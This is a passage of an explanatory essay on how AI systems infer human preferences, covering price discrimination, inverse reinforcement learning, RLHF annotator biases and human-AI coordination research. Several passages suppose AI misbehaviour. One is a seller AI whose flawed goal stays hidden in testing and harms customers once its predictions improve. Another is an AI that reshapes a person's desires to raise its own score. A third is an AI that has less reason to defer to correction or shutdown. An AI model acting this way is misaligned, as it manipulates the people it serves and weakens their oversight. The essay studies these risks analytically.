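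The seller might instead have a predictor that identifies only the people who value the good at 1. The seller would then charge them 1 and everyone else 2. The table lists the four cases in order of accuracy, measured by average log loss when the seller predicts a buyer's value.

| What the seller can tell | Groups and prices | Average log loss | Seller earns per buyer | Buyers gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
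| Nothing | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 at price 2 | 1.10 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Which of two mixed groups | 1, 1, 2, 3 at price 1; 2, 3 at price 2 | 0.92 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Who values the good at 1 | 1, 1 at price 1; 2, 2, 3, 3 at price 2 | 0.46 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| Everyone's value | each at their own value | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The seller's earnings never fall as its model improves, which Good's theorem would lead us to expect. The buyers' gain doubles, then returns to its starting level, and then falls to zero.

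Bergemann and colleagues prove that three limits apply to any such sorting. Buyers can't lose, since nobody has to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would with a single price, since it can always ignore its information. And the two together can't gain more than the good is worth to everyone who might buy it. Their main theorem is that every combination of gains within these limits results from some way of sorting the buyers. In the example, the seller can end up with anything from 4/3 to 2, and the buyers with anything from nothing to whatever remains of the 2. We can therefore conclude almost nothing about whether customers benefit from a seller's information about them just from knowing that the seller has some.

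In a draft with the same title, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) describe how to sort buyers into groups in the way that benefits buyers most. The first group contains everyone with the lowest value and the same fraction of the buyers at each higher value. That fraction is chosen so that the seller earns as much from the group by charging the lowest value as by charging its usual single price. In the example, the fraction is one half. One repeats this with the remaining buyers and the next-lowest value until the usual price is reached. High-value buyers end up paying low prices because the seller can't separate them from people who would refuse to pay more.

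This outcome is fragile because the seller earns the same at the low price as at its usual one, so the buyers' gain depends on which it picks. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single sorting can therefore give very different results. Suppose there are eighteen buyers, six who value the good at 1, six at 2 and six at 3, sorted into three groups. The first group has six buyers who value it at 1, two at 2 and four at 3. The second has one who values it at 2 and two at 3, and the third has the remaining three, who all value it at 2. Prices of 1, 2 and 3 each earn the seller 12 in the first group, and prices of 2 and 3 each earn 6 in the second. If the seller always picks the lowest of its equally profitable prices, buyers gain an average of 2/3 each. If it always picks the highest, they gain nothing. The seller earns an average of 4/3 per buyer in both cases. Whoever sorts the buyers can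 remove the tie by leaving a few of the higher-value buyers out of the first group, which reduces the buyers' gain very little.

The other weakness is that the seller would never choose this sorting if it could have full information, so someone else has to decide what it learns. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company with a lot of data about consumers. If the company sold the data to sellers, it would have a reason to sell as much as possible. If it released the data for free to help consumers, it would choose a partial sorting. But consumers would still have a reason to mislead the company. In the example with six buyers, two value the good at 3, and chance decides which of them pays 1 and which pays 2, so each would gain by appearing to value it at 1.

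The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur. Most real customer data is not designed to help customers. The economist Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 what happens when a seller splits a market into two groups with linear demand (each equal rise in price loses the same number of sales). If both groups would buy at a single price, charging them separate prices leaves total sales unchanged but sends some of the goods to people who value them less, so the total gain from trade falls. Bergemann and colleagues also study a variant in which the seller can offer different quantities at different prices. The range of possible outcomes is smaller in that variant but still very large.

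Later work has corrected and extended the theory without changing its main result. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to the secondary claim that an outcome can always be reproduced with at most one group for each price, but shows that the main theorem stands. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir, 2026) considers regulators and platforms, who set one policy for many markets and rarely know how many buyers there are at each value. If the possible values are 1, 2 and 3 but their frequencies can be anything, buyers can gain at most 5/6 each on average. They reach this limit without any sorting in a market with the same proportions as the group of twelve, provided the seller charges 1. If values can be any number up to some maximum, the limit is about 37% of that maximum, and buyers can again reach it without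 sorting. Information about individual buyers can help them when the seller would otherwise charge too much, but buyers do best in markets where the seller has no reason to charge a high price.

### Goals that partly overlap

A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale and disagree only about the price. A viewer and an engagement recommender both do better with a video she enjoys. Better predictions help the AI find more of these sales and videos, but they also make it more effective at pursuing its own interests where they differ from the person's. Which effect is larger depends on what the AI could already do. The rough predictor helps buyers because it brings in people who would otherwise have gone without. A perfect predictor adds no more sales, since everyone is already buying, and only takes away the buyers' gains.

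Accurate predictions can hurt buyers even when the seller cares about them. Suppose the seller in the example values a gain of 1 to buyers as much as 0.6 of its own profit. With no information, a price of 1 earns it 1 per buyer and leaves buyers with an average gain of 1, for a total of 1.6 by its own standard. A price of 2 gives a total of only 1.53, so it charges 1, and its customers gain three times as much as the selfish seller's. But if it learns to predict every buyer's value, it will charge each of them exactly that, because it still values 1 of profit more than a gain of 1 to buyers. The buyers then gain nothing, just as they do with the selfish seller.

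| The seller's information | Buyers gain per person, selfish seller | Buyers gain per person, partly caring seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| Which of two mixed groups | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Everyone's value | 0 | 0 |

The partly caring seller charged a low price because it wanted everyone to have the good and couldn't charge some people more than others. A developer who tested it before its predictions were accurate would see generous prices and might conclude that its goal was close enough to the customers' own. The flaw in its goal would harm customers only once its model of them improved.

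A more accurate model of a person's preferences can also make an assistant less useful even when the assistant and the person want the same thing, if the person makes mistakes and has the final say. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that ranks options and shows the person only the top few. The person chooses among these but sometimes mistakes a worse option for a better one.

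In the paper's example, Alice is choosing between three routes. Route 1 is best for her, then route 2, then route 3, but 10% of the time she mistakes route 2 for the best, so on her own she takes the best route 90% of the time. An assistant that ranked the routes correctly and showed her the top two would offer routes 1 and 2, so she would still be wrong 10% of the time. An assistant that wrongly ranked route 3 above route 2 would offer routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those two, so she would always take the best route.

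To see when this kind of error helps, Song and colleagues compare two assistants that are identical except that one swaps two options in its ranking, placing the worse one higher. The person is then less likely to end up with the better option, since she sees it less often. She is more likely to pick each of the other options, because the rival she now sees beside them is easier to reject. The swap harms her if the better option is her favourite, and helps her if the two swapped options are the ones she values least. When only her favourite has value to her, the best ranking places it first and lists everything else in reverse order of her preference, so that the options she is most likely to mistake for it come last.

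Between these extremes, the result depends on how much the options differ in value and how reliably she chooses. Song and colleagues give an example with four options worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 to the person, in which swapping the second and third in the assistant's ranking helps her. She loses very little if she ends up with 1 instead of 2, and she becomes more likely to recognise the option worth 100. The swap hurts her if the two swapped options are nearly as good as her favourite. It usually also hurts her if her choices are close to random, because she then gains little from an easier comparison.

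Song and colleagues call the assistant that misranks the routes misaligned because its ranking differs from Alice's. But an assistant that knew both Alice's preferences and her tendency to confuse routes 1 and 2 would show her routes 1 and 3 on purpose, so their result is not really a case for ignorance. Accurate knowledge of her preferences fell short because the assistant didn't also know about her mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong think knowledge of people's mistakes is the most dangerous kind for an AI to have, but here a helper needs it to do its job well.

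When an assistant serves many people, the options that help one person may leave out another's favourite. Song and colleagues describe a population in which 99% of people share one set of preferences and 1% have completely different ones. The assistant that produces the most total benefit fits the majority perfectly but leaves the minority worse off than if they had chosen without it. Occasionally showing a different option can help, because most of the majority will usually recognise it as irrelevant and ignore it, while the people who want it gain a lot.

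They also tested menus on about 5,000 people's rankings of five kinds of sushi, allowing three kinds on each menu. The rankings were real, but the researchers simulated people's mistakes and assigned each kind a value based on its position in a person's ranking. When people often misjudged what they would like, a short menu helped a large share of them. Once people became accurate enough, the share that benefited fell for every menu the researchers tried, because people who can reliably find their favourite gain little from a shorter list and lose out if their favourite is missing.

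## What predicting people's choices reveals about their preferences

An AI that is meant to serve someone's preferences usually has to infer them from what the person does. Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning because it searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. A person's choices depend on both their reward function, which represents what they want, and their planner, which turns those wants into choices. An AI can therefore predict the choices perfectly without knowing either the reward function or the planner.

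### Many preferences behind the same behaviour

Suppose that the viewer who wants to be asleep by eleven watches the next episode every night, and that an AI predicts this perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann, in the result they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, show how many explanations remain open. Here are five for the viewer:

| Her planner | Reward for bed | Reward for another episode | What a helper should do |
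|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | 0 | 1 | Play the episode |
| Always takes the worst option | 0 | −1 | Stop the series |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Anything, since she doesn't care |
| Favours whatever is already on the screen | 0.8 | 0.3 | Stop the series |
| The opposite of the planner in the row above | −0.8 | −0.3 | Play the episode |

The first three explanations are available for any behaviour whatsoever. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever a person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the person comes out as perfectly rational. If we make those rewards negative, the person comes out as perfectly anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate. The last row uses a trick that works for any planner p. They define its opposite, −p, as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then

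$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so every explanation has a twin that predicts the same behaviour from exactly opposite preferences. The fixed habit shows that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, since someone who ignores her preferences could have any preferences at all.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so it doesn't matter which version the AI infers. A rational person's behaviour in one environment may fit several reward functions, but watching her in enough different environments can distinguish between them. Watching an irrational person in more environments may not help, because the explanations in the table can be extended to cover everything she would ever do.

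An AI in this position can't do much to limit the damage. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the viewer and the other −1, and the AI doesn't know which is which. If it chooses wrongly, she loses 2 compared with the better option. Tossing a coin lowers her expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that generalizes this result. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

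### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument then takes two short steps. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour already contains the policy π, because a program can run p on R to get it. And once a program has π, it needs only a few more lines to build a degenerate pair, such as the fixed habit p_π with a reward of zero everywhere. So for every pair that fits,

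$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of those few extra lines. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as the simplest explanation there is. The twin (−p, −R) is also about as simple as (p, R), since it only adds two minus signs.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't remove it either, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair.

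They also argue, without proving it, that the right explanation is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so the right explanation would contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

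This part of the argument is weaker because it concerns the complexity of our judgements of rationality, and the process that generates the behaviour could be simpler than those judgements. If the shortest program that predicts the viewer uses something like her preferences, the right explanation might be nearly as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, the AI could not tell which explanation was right by comparing their simplicity.

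Two explanations of the viewer can make identical predictions but imply opposite actions for a helper. Physics doesn't have this problem, because two theories that make identical predictions in every situation are equally good for building a bridge. This answers another possible objection, that the argument would also apply to physics, which gets by without special assumptions to exclude a "law" that merely lists everything that has happened in the universe.

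### Do modest assumptions suffice?

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function will allow a system to infer the rest from data. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as rational or as a likely preference, which observation alone can't settle. People infer one another's preferences every day and often agree about them, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

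A modest one is that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't, apart from a few familiar biases. That excludes the anti-rational viewer and the one with a fixed habit. It doesn't tell the AI how strong her biases are, and her preferences may depend on that. Suppose that she now watches on 80% of nights, and that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{watch})}{P(\text{bed})} = d + b,$$

where d is how much more she values watching than going to bed, and b is the pull of a screen that is already on. The left-hand side is 1.39. If b is 0, she prefers watching by 1.39. If b is 2, she prefers bed by 0.61. The AI's prediction is the same either way.

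Another observation can help, but only if we make another assumption. Suppose that when she chooses a bedtime at noon, with the screen off, she picks the early one 73% of the time. If the screen doesn't bias her at noon, then d is −1.0 and b is 2.39, so she prefers bed and has a strong bias. But someone who thinks people underrate a good episode at noon could treat the night-time choice as unbiased and conclude from the same data that she prefers watching by 1.39.

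So modest assumptions can be enough, but they have to be the right ones, and we can't identify those from more data of the same kind. The same difficulty arises if we try to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations across similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Asking the viewer what she wants is sensible, but her answer is also behaviour, and treating it as sincere and well informed is a normative assumption too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values.

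They suggest that it may help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's thinking as a program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

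This works only if we know what the parts of the program mean, which is much harder for a brain than for a few lines of code with helpful labels. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this difficulty in a comment to Armstrong. He guessed Armstrong would say that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a function that takes a snapshot of it and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

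### Does a better model of choosing give better inferred preferences?

Hong and colleagues ask whether improving an imperfect account of the planner necessarily makes the inferred preferences more accurate.

In their set-up, a list of numbers θ describes the reward function. It might contain the value of reaching a goal, for example. The person's real way of choosing is π*(a | s; θ), the probability of action a in situation s if her reward function were θ. The researchers' model of it is π̃(a | s; θ). They observe n choices and pick the θ that makes those choices most probable under their model:

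$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta).$$

This is the same average log loss, used here to infer preferences. The error in the inferred preferences θ̃ is their squared distance from the true value θ*, ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

Their first main result, Theorem 2, is discouraging because it shows that a model can be very close to a person's behavior and still lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. For any task with continuous actions, any model, any set of observed choices and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that tolerance in every situation and for every reward function. The observed choices are the most likely ones for that person, yet the error in the inferred preferences is more than half the largest squared error possible.

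A version of the paper's example shows how this can happen. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so she likes high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. If she picks 0.9, a noisily rational model infers that θ is near 1. But suppose her θ is really near 0, and she behaves as the model predicts for that θ except that she is unusually fond of exactly 0.9. Her probability density has a spike there, 100 high and 0.00001 wide. The spike contains only 0.1% of her total probability and adds about 0.004 to the KL divergence. The model therefore predicts her choices almost perfectly, but when she picks 0.9, it still infers a θ near 1 although the true value is near 0.

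Hong and colleagues consider such a person very unlikely, since her oddities would have to fall exactly on the choices that the researchers happened to record. Their second main result, Theorem 3, therefore adds an assumption, strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must be a single hill that bends downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Each observed choice then points towards one region of possible preferences, and c measures how sharply. Under this assumption,

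$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The left side averages over the sets of choices that researchers might record, and the right side averages over the situations the person actually encounters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, so the typical error is at most about 0.45. Reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value halves the limit on the typical error.

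Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails, although it often sounds natural. Making chocolate more rewarding, for example, shouldn't make someone who already prefers it choose vanilla. But other exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose a prize is worth θ units of effort. A short road takes 1 unit and carries a 20% risk of losing the prize, and a long road takes 3 units and is safe. A sensible person goes to her garden bench instead if θ is below 1.25, takes the short road if it is between 1.25 and 10, and takes the long road if it is above 10. If the bench and the long road are to the left of her front door and the short road is to the right, a left turn means that she cares very little about the prize or a great deal. The probability of a left turn therefore has two peaks when plotted against θ, and a small error in the model could move the estimate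 of θ from one to the other.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Theorem 3 does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues set the earlier problem aside by assuming that exactly one θ would best fit the data if the researchers knew the true planner. Developers also cannot compute Hong and colleagues' measure of accuracy, because it compares the model with the person at her *true* reward function, which nobody knows.

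A system that ignores the pull of the screen can set d to 1.39 and perfectly predict how often the viewer watches. If her true d is −1, then under the same model someone with her preferences would watch on 27% of nights. She watches on 80%, so the divergence in Theorem 3 is 0.61. A developer who sees prediction error fall therefore can't conclude that the inferred preferences are getting more accurate. To make them more accurate, the developer has to improve the model of how people with given preferences would choose.

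Even that kind of improvement doesn't always help. Hong and colleagues write that, if their assumptions hold, refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. But their theorem only limits the error, which can rise even as the limit falls. Suppose the viewer is indifferent between watching and bed. On half of nights she is tired, which adds 1 to her log odds of watching, and on the other half her partner goes to bed early, which subtracts 1. She watches half the time overall, so a model without biases correctly infers that d is 0. A better model includes the tiredness but not the partner. Its divergence is 0.055 instead of 0.111, but it infers that she prefers bed by 0.5. The simpler model had two errors that cancelled out, and correcting only one made the inference worse.

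The paper also derives limits for particular biases. For someone who undervalues the future, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* the discount factors of the model and the person. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the limit comes to 100. A model that simply guessed all five actions with equal probability would never have a divergence above 1.61. The formula guarantees that the error vanishes as the model becomes perfect, but it can say very little about a model that is merely good.

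The case for optimism therefore rests mostly on the experiments. In three small grid worlds, simulated people tried to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava. They could stop instead at a nearer point worth 1. They moved in a direction they hadn't chosen 30% of the time. Some underestimated that risk, and others undervalued the future. The researchers' model assumed that people were noisily rational and had neither bias. In all three worlds, when the model's predictions diverged only slightly from people's choices, the errors in the inferred value of the goal were also small.

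Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from players who misjudged their engines or were still learning. The researchers then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved their model of the player from near-perfect play towards this network, the inferred position became more accurate.

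These results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. Each system had to infer only one number. In the test with human data, every improved model was a blend of the old model and the right answer, so each improvement led straight towards the truth. Psychologists improving a theory of human choice have no such guarantee, and may well fix one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it.

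In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate allow the reward function to take any form and ask when a wrong model of how a person chooses still leads to a reward function whose best behaviour is correct. If the model assumes noisy rationality, the person's exact probabilities don't matter as long as her most likely action in each situation is the best one. But none of the standard models reliably leads to such a reward function if the discount factor or the account of how actions lead to outcomes is wrong. In a 2024 follow-up, they concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

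Those are the same two kinds of error that did little harm in the grid worlds. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues already knew almost everything about the reward function. If a reward function can take any form, one can shift rewards earlier or later along a path without changing what someone with a particular discount factor would do, but someone with a different discount factor might respond quite differently. This kind of shift isn't possible when the only unknown is the value of one goal. How much an imperfect human model matters therefore depends on how much the AI knows in advance about what people could want.

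### When biases help the inference

A realistic model has the clearest advantage when people make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a system that infers people's preferences together with their possible biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe and gives in to a doughnut shop on the way. A noisily rational model treats the visit as evidence that she prefers doughnuts, and repeated visits strengthen that conclusion. A system that allows for temptation can also treat her route towards the cafe as evidence that she prefers to eat there.

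Chan, Critch and Dragan reported in *Human irrationality* (2021) that a system can infer an irrational person's preferences better than a perfectly rational person's, if it knows what kind of irrationality she has. If the viewer were perfectly rational and preferred bed, she would go to bed every night, whether she preferred it slightly or enormously. If she is noisily rational and the system knows how noisy, it can infer how strong her preference is from how often she mistakenly stays up. Going to bed on 62% of nights indicates a preference of 0.5, and going on 95% of nights indicates a preference of 3.

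*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves a related result about people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. It first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. An AI can find this person's favourite by simply predicting that she likes whatever she chose last, and its total loss is at most slightly more than hers. But no method can reliably recover the rest of her reward function, because once she has settled on thrillers, she has no reason to show whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

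The second kind of learner gradually finds out her true rewards but remains noisily rational. An AI can then infer the whole reward function by counting how often she chooses each option. If her choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns, and the noise has its standard strength, thrillers are worth 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks over time. The method requires the AI to know how noisy her choices are, which is an assumption about the planner.

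Knowing a person's favourite is enough for some purposes. If a viewer likes thrillers best, a service that only has to play her a film tonight can ignore her views on westerns. But an assistant that has to choose when thrillers are unavailable, or weigh a film against an early night, also needs to know how strong her preferences are.

### When a deliberately wrong model does better

A number called the rationality coefficient, β, sets how noisy people's choices are. People choose at random when β is 0 and almost always choose the best option when it is large. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system assumes the wrong β. They simulated people at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and gave the system 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They then compared the probability that the system and the simulated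 person each gave to the best action in each situation.

With little data, the system did best when it assumed that people were less rational than they were. With more data, getting β right mattered more, though a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. A lower β makes each choice weaker evidence, so a system that underestimates β is less likely to draw a strong conclusion from a single demonstration. Suppose option A is better by 1 under one theory, option B is better by 1 under another, and the person picks A. That choice favours the first theory by 7.4 to 1 if β is 2, but by only 1.6 to 1 if β is 0.5.

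This result doesn't show that ignorance about people is useful, because the system has to approximate and the false β may be compensating for errors elsewhere. A system that started with sound beliefs and calculated exactly could not expect to gain from a false β. The experiment also measured how well the system matched good behaviour, which it could do without inferring the right rewards.

A more direct way to avoid jumping to conclusions is to track uncertainty. The system built by Bajgar and colleagues estimates how plausible each possible reward function is instead of choosing one. In 100 random grid worlds, after five short demonstrations, its 90% ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an older method's ranges. Acting on the average estimate scored 71 with the new method and −22 with the old one, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best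 possible behaviour scores 100. The simulated people in this test chose exactly as the system assumed. Real people wouldn't, and a system can be confidently wrong about them if it pairs every reward function it considers with the same mistaken model of how people choose.

### What annotators believe, and where they go wrong

Many AI developers hire annotators to compare pairs of outputs, then infer a reward function from the annotators' choices. The usual models assume that an annotator judges either what happened in each output or how good each action would be if the AI acted perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) argues that annotators also consider what they think the AI is capable of. For example, two people may both want a self-driving car to get them somewhere quickly and safely, but the one who trusts the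 car may prefer a fast road along a cliff, and the one who doesn't may prefer a slow road inland.

To test this, the team showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of the car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. Still, a system that ignored people's beliefs about how well the car drives would wrongly infer that the groups valued caution differently.

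Training usually went better when annotators had correct beliefs about the AI, but not always. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, some AIs moved at random part of the time, and simulated annotators held different beliefs about how often. When half the moves were random, annotators who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for annotators who assumed the AI had perfect control. But when 10% of the moves were random, annotators who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the better score, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

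Annotators also make ordinary errors of reasoning. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers have a language model estimate the probability D that bias explains an annotator's choice, and then set β separately for each comparison:

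$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-D)}}.$$

Here t is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If t is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias has a β of 0.95. A choice with an 80% chance of bias has a β of 0.05, so it barely affects the inferred reward function.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke such errors. They simulated annotators who usually gave the biased answer three times as often as the right one. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained without it. It was clear what counted as a mistake because the questions had known answers, but many comparisons have none. If an annotator prefers a warm reply to a blunt one, the language model has to classify that as a bias or a preference, and that classification is one of the normative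 assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a system can't do without.

### Changing people's responses to fit the model

Developers can try to get people to answer as the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed people the quantities that the model uses, trained them to judge as it assumes, or reworded the question. All three approaches brought people's answers closer to the model. The aim was to change how people turned their reward functions into answers without changing the reward functions themselves. Dandekar and colleagues similarly recommend telling annotators about an AI's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of comparisons.

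This approach is practical because a simple planner that people follow is easier to work with than a realistic one that nobody has managed to write down. It also avoids giving the AI a detailed account of people's biases, which Gorman and Armstrong consider more dangerous for it to know than people's preferences. But it works only where developers control the setting, since they can train annotators but not everyone whose everyday behaviour an assistant will observe. It is also hard to verify that an intervention changed only the planner, because nobody can observe a reward function directly. For example, annotators who learn to ignore how an answer makes them feel may be correcting a bias or leaving out something they care about.

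The risk is greater if the AI itself chooses how to influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can either serve a person as she is or change what she pursues. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the view that only her original preferences count, and 5% to the view that whatever she pursues afterwards is what she really wants. Serving her as she is scores 10 on either view, since her preferences stay the same. Giving her a new desire that is very easy to satisfy scores 100 by the new desire and 6 by her original preferences. The AI chooses to change her because the expected score is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, compared with 10 for serving her as she is.

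In this example, an AI that gave the new desire no weight would leave her alone. But if she sometimes chooses badly by her own standards, even that AI could gain by overriding her choices and making her pursue her original preferences perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet account for self-determination, so it includes no penalty for overriding her choices.

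## An AI that shares the person's goal: better help and less deference

Suppose an AI shares the person's goal, so that an outcome is good for the AI exactly when it is good by her standards. This is the strongest case for an accurate model of her preferences, because the AI has nothing to gain by using that knowledge against her. In experiments, such an AI usually helps more when its model of the person is better. But the same knowledge gives it less reason to defer to her, that is, to let her correct it, overrule it or switch it off.

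### Partners trained on human play

Game-playing AIs often learn by playing with copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why this works in competition but can fail in cooperation. If an AI plans for a perfect opponent, a human opponent's mistakes can only help it. In the paper's competitive example, the AI expects 3 points and gets 7. But an AI that plans for a perfect partner needs the person to make the moves it expects. In the cooperative example, the person makes a different move, and the AI gets 1 point, the worst result available, instead of the 8 it expected.

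They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players try to serve as many soups as they can before time runs out. To make each soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook. The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. Some AI partners then trained with this model of human play, while others trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar AIs.

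The AIs that had learned from one another did very well together but much worse with a stand-in for a person, a second imitation network trained on separate games. Partners trained with the human model did better with the stand-in. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of partner. Partners trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than those trained with copies of themselves (p = 0.01) or with a population of AIs (p < 0.01). They were ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues guess that it shrank because people learned to work around their partner's odd habits, which the stand-in couldn't do.

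Some of those habits were odd. In one kitchen, the AI trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, and waited for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In another, it moved as if everyone would walk round the kitchen in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

An imperfect human model can also do harm. The researchers built a planner that calculated near-optimal moves from a prediction of what its partner would do. The planner did well with the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it used the imitation network from the other set of games, even though that network was accurate enough for training. This result comes from only the two kitchens where planning was feasible.

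Carroll and colleagues mention another possible explanation for their main result. The human model behaved more randomly than a trained AI, so perhaps it helped only by exposing its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because training with a population should have had the same benefit and didn't. Later work makes it somewhat more plausible that variety can provide part of the benefit. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four AIs with 25 people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi, which had trained on a diverse set of conventions for working together, scored above the average for people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045).

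The training partners also have to vary in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an AI trained with many skilled partners who all made the highest-scoring soup. When a person who disliked onions picked up only tomatoes, the AI ignored this, and the pair produced worthless mixtures of onions and tomatoes. The paper recommends adding training partners with unusual preferences, even ones that score badly by the rules of the game.

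### Assistants that don't know the goal

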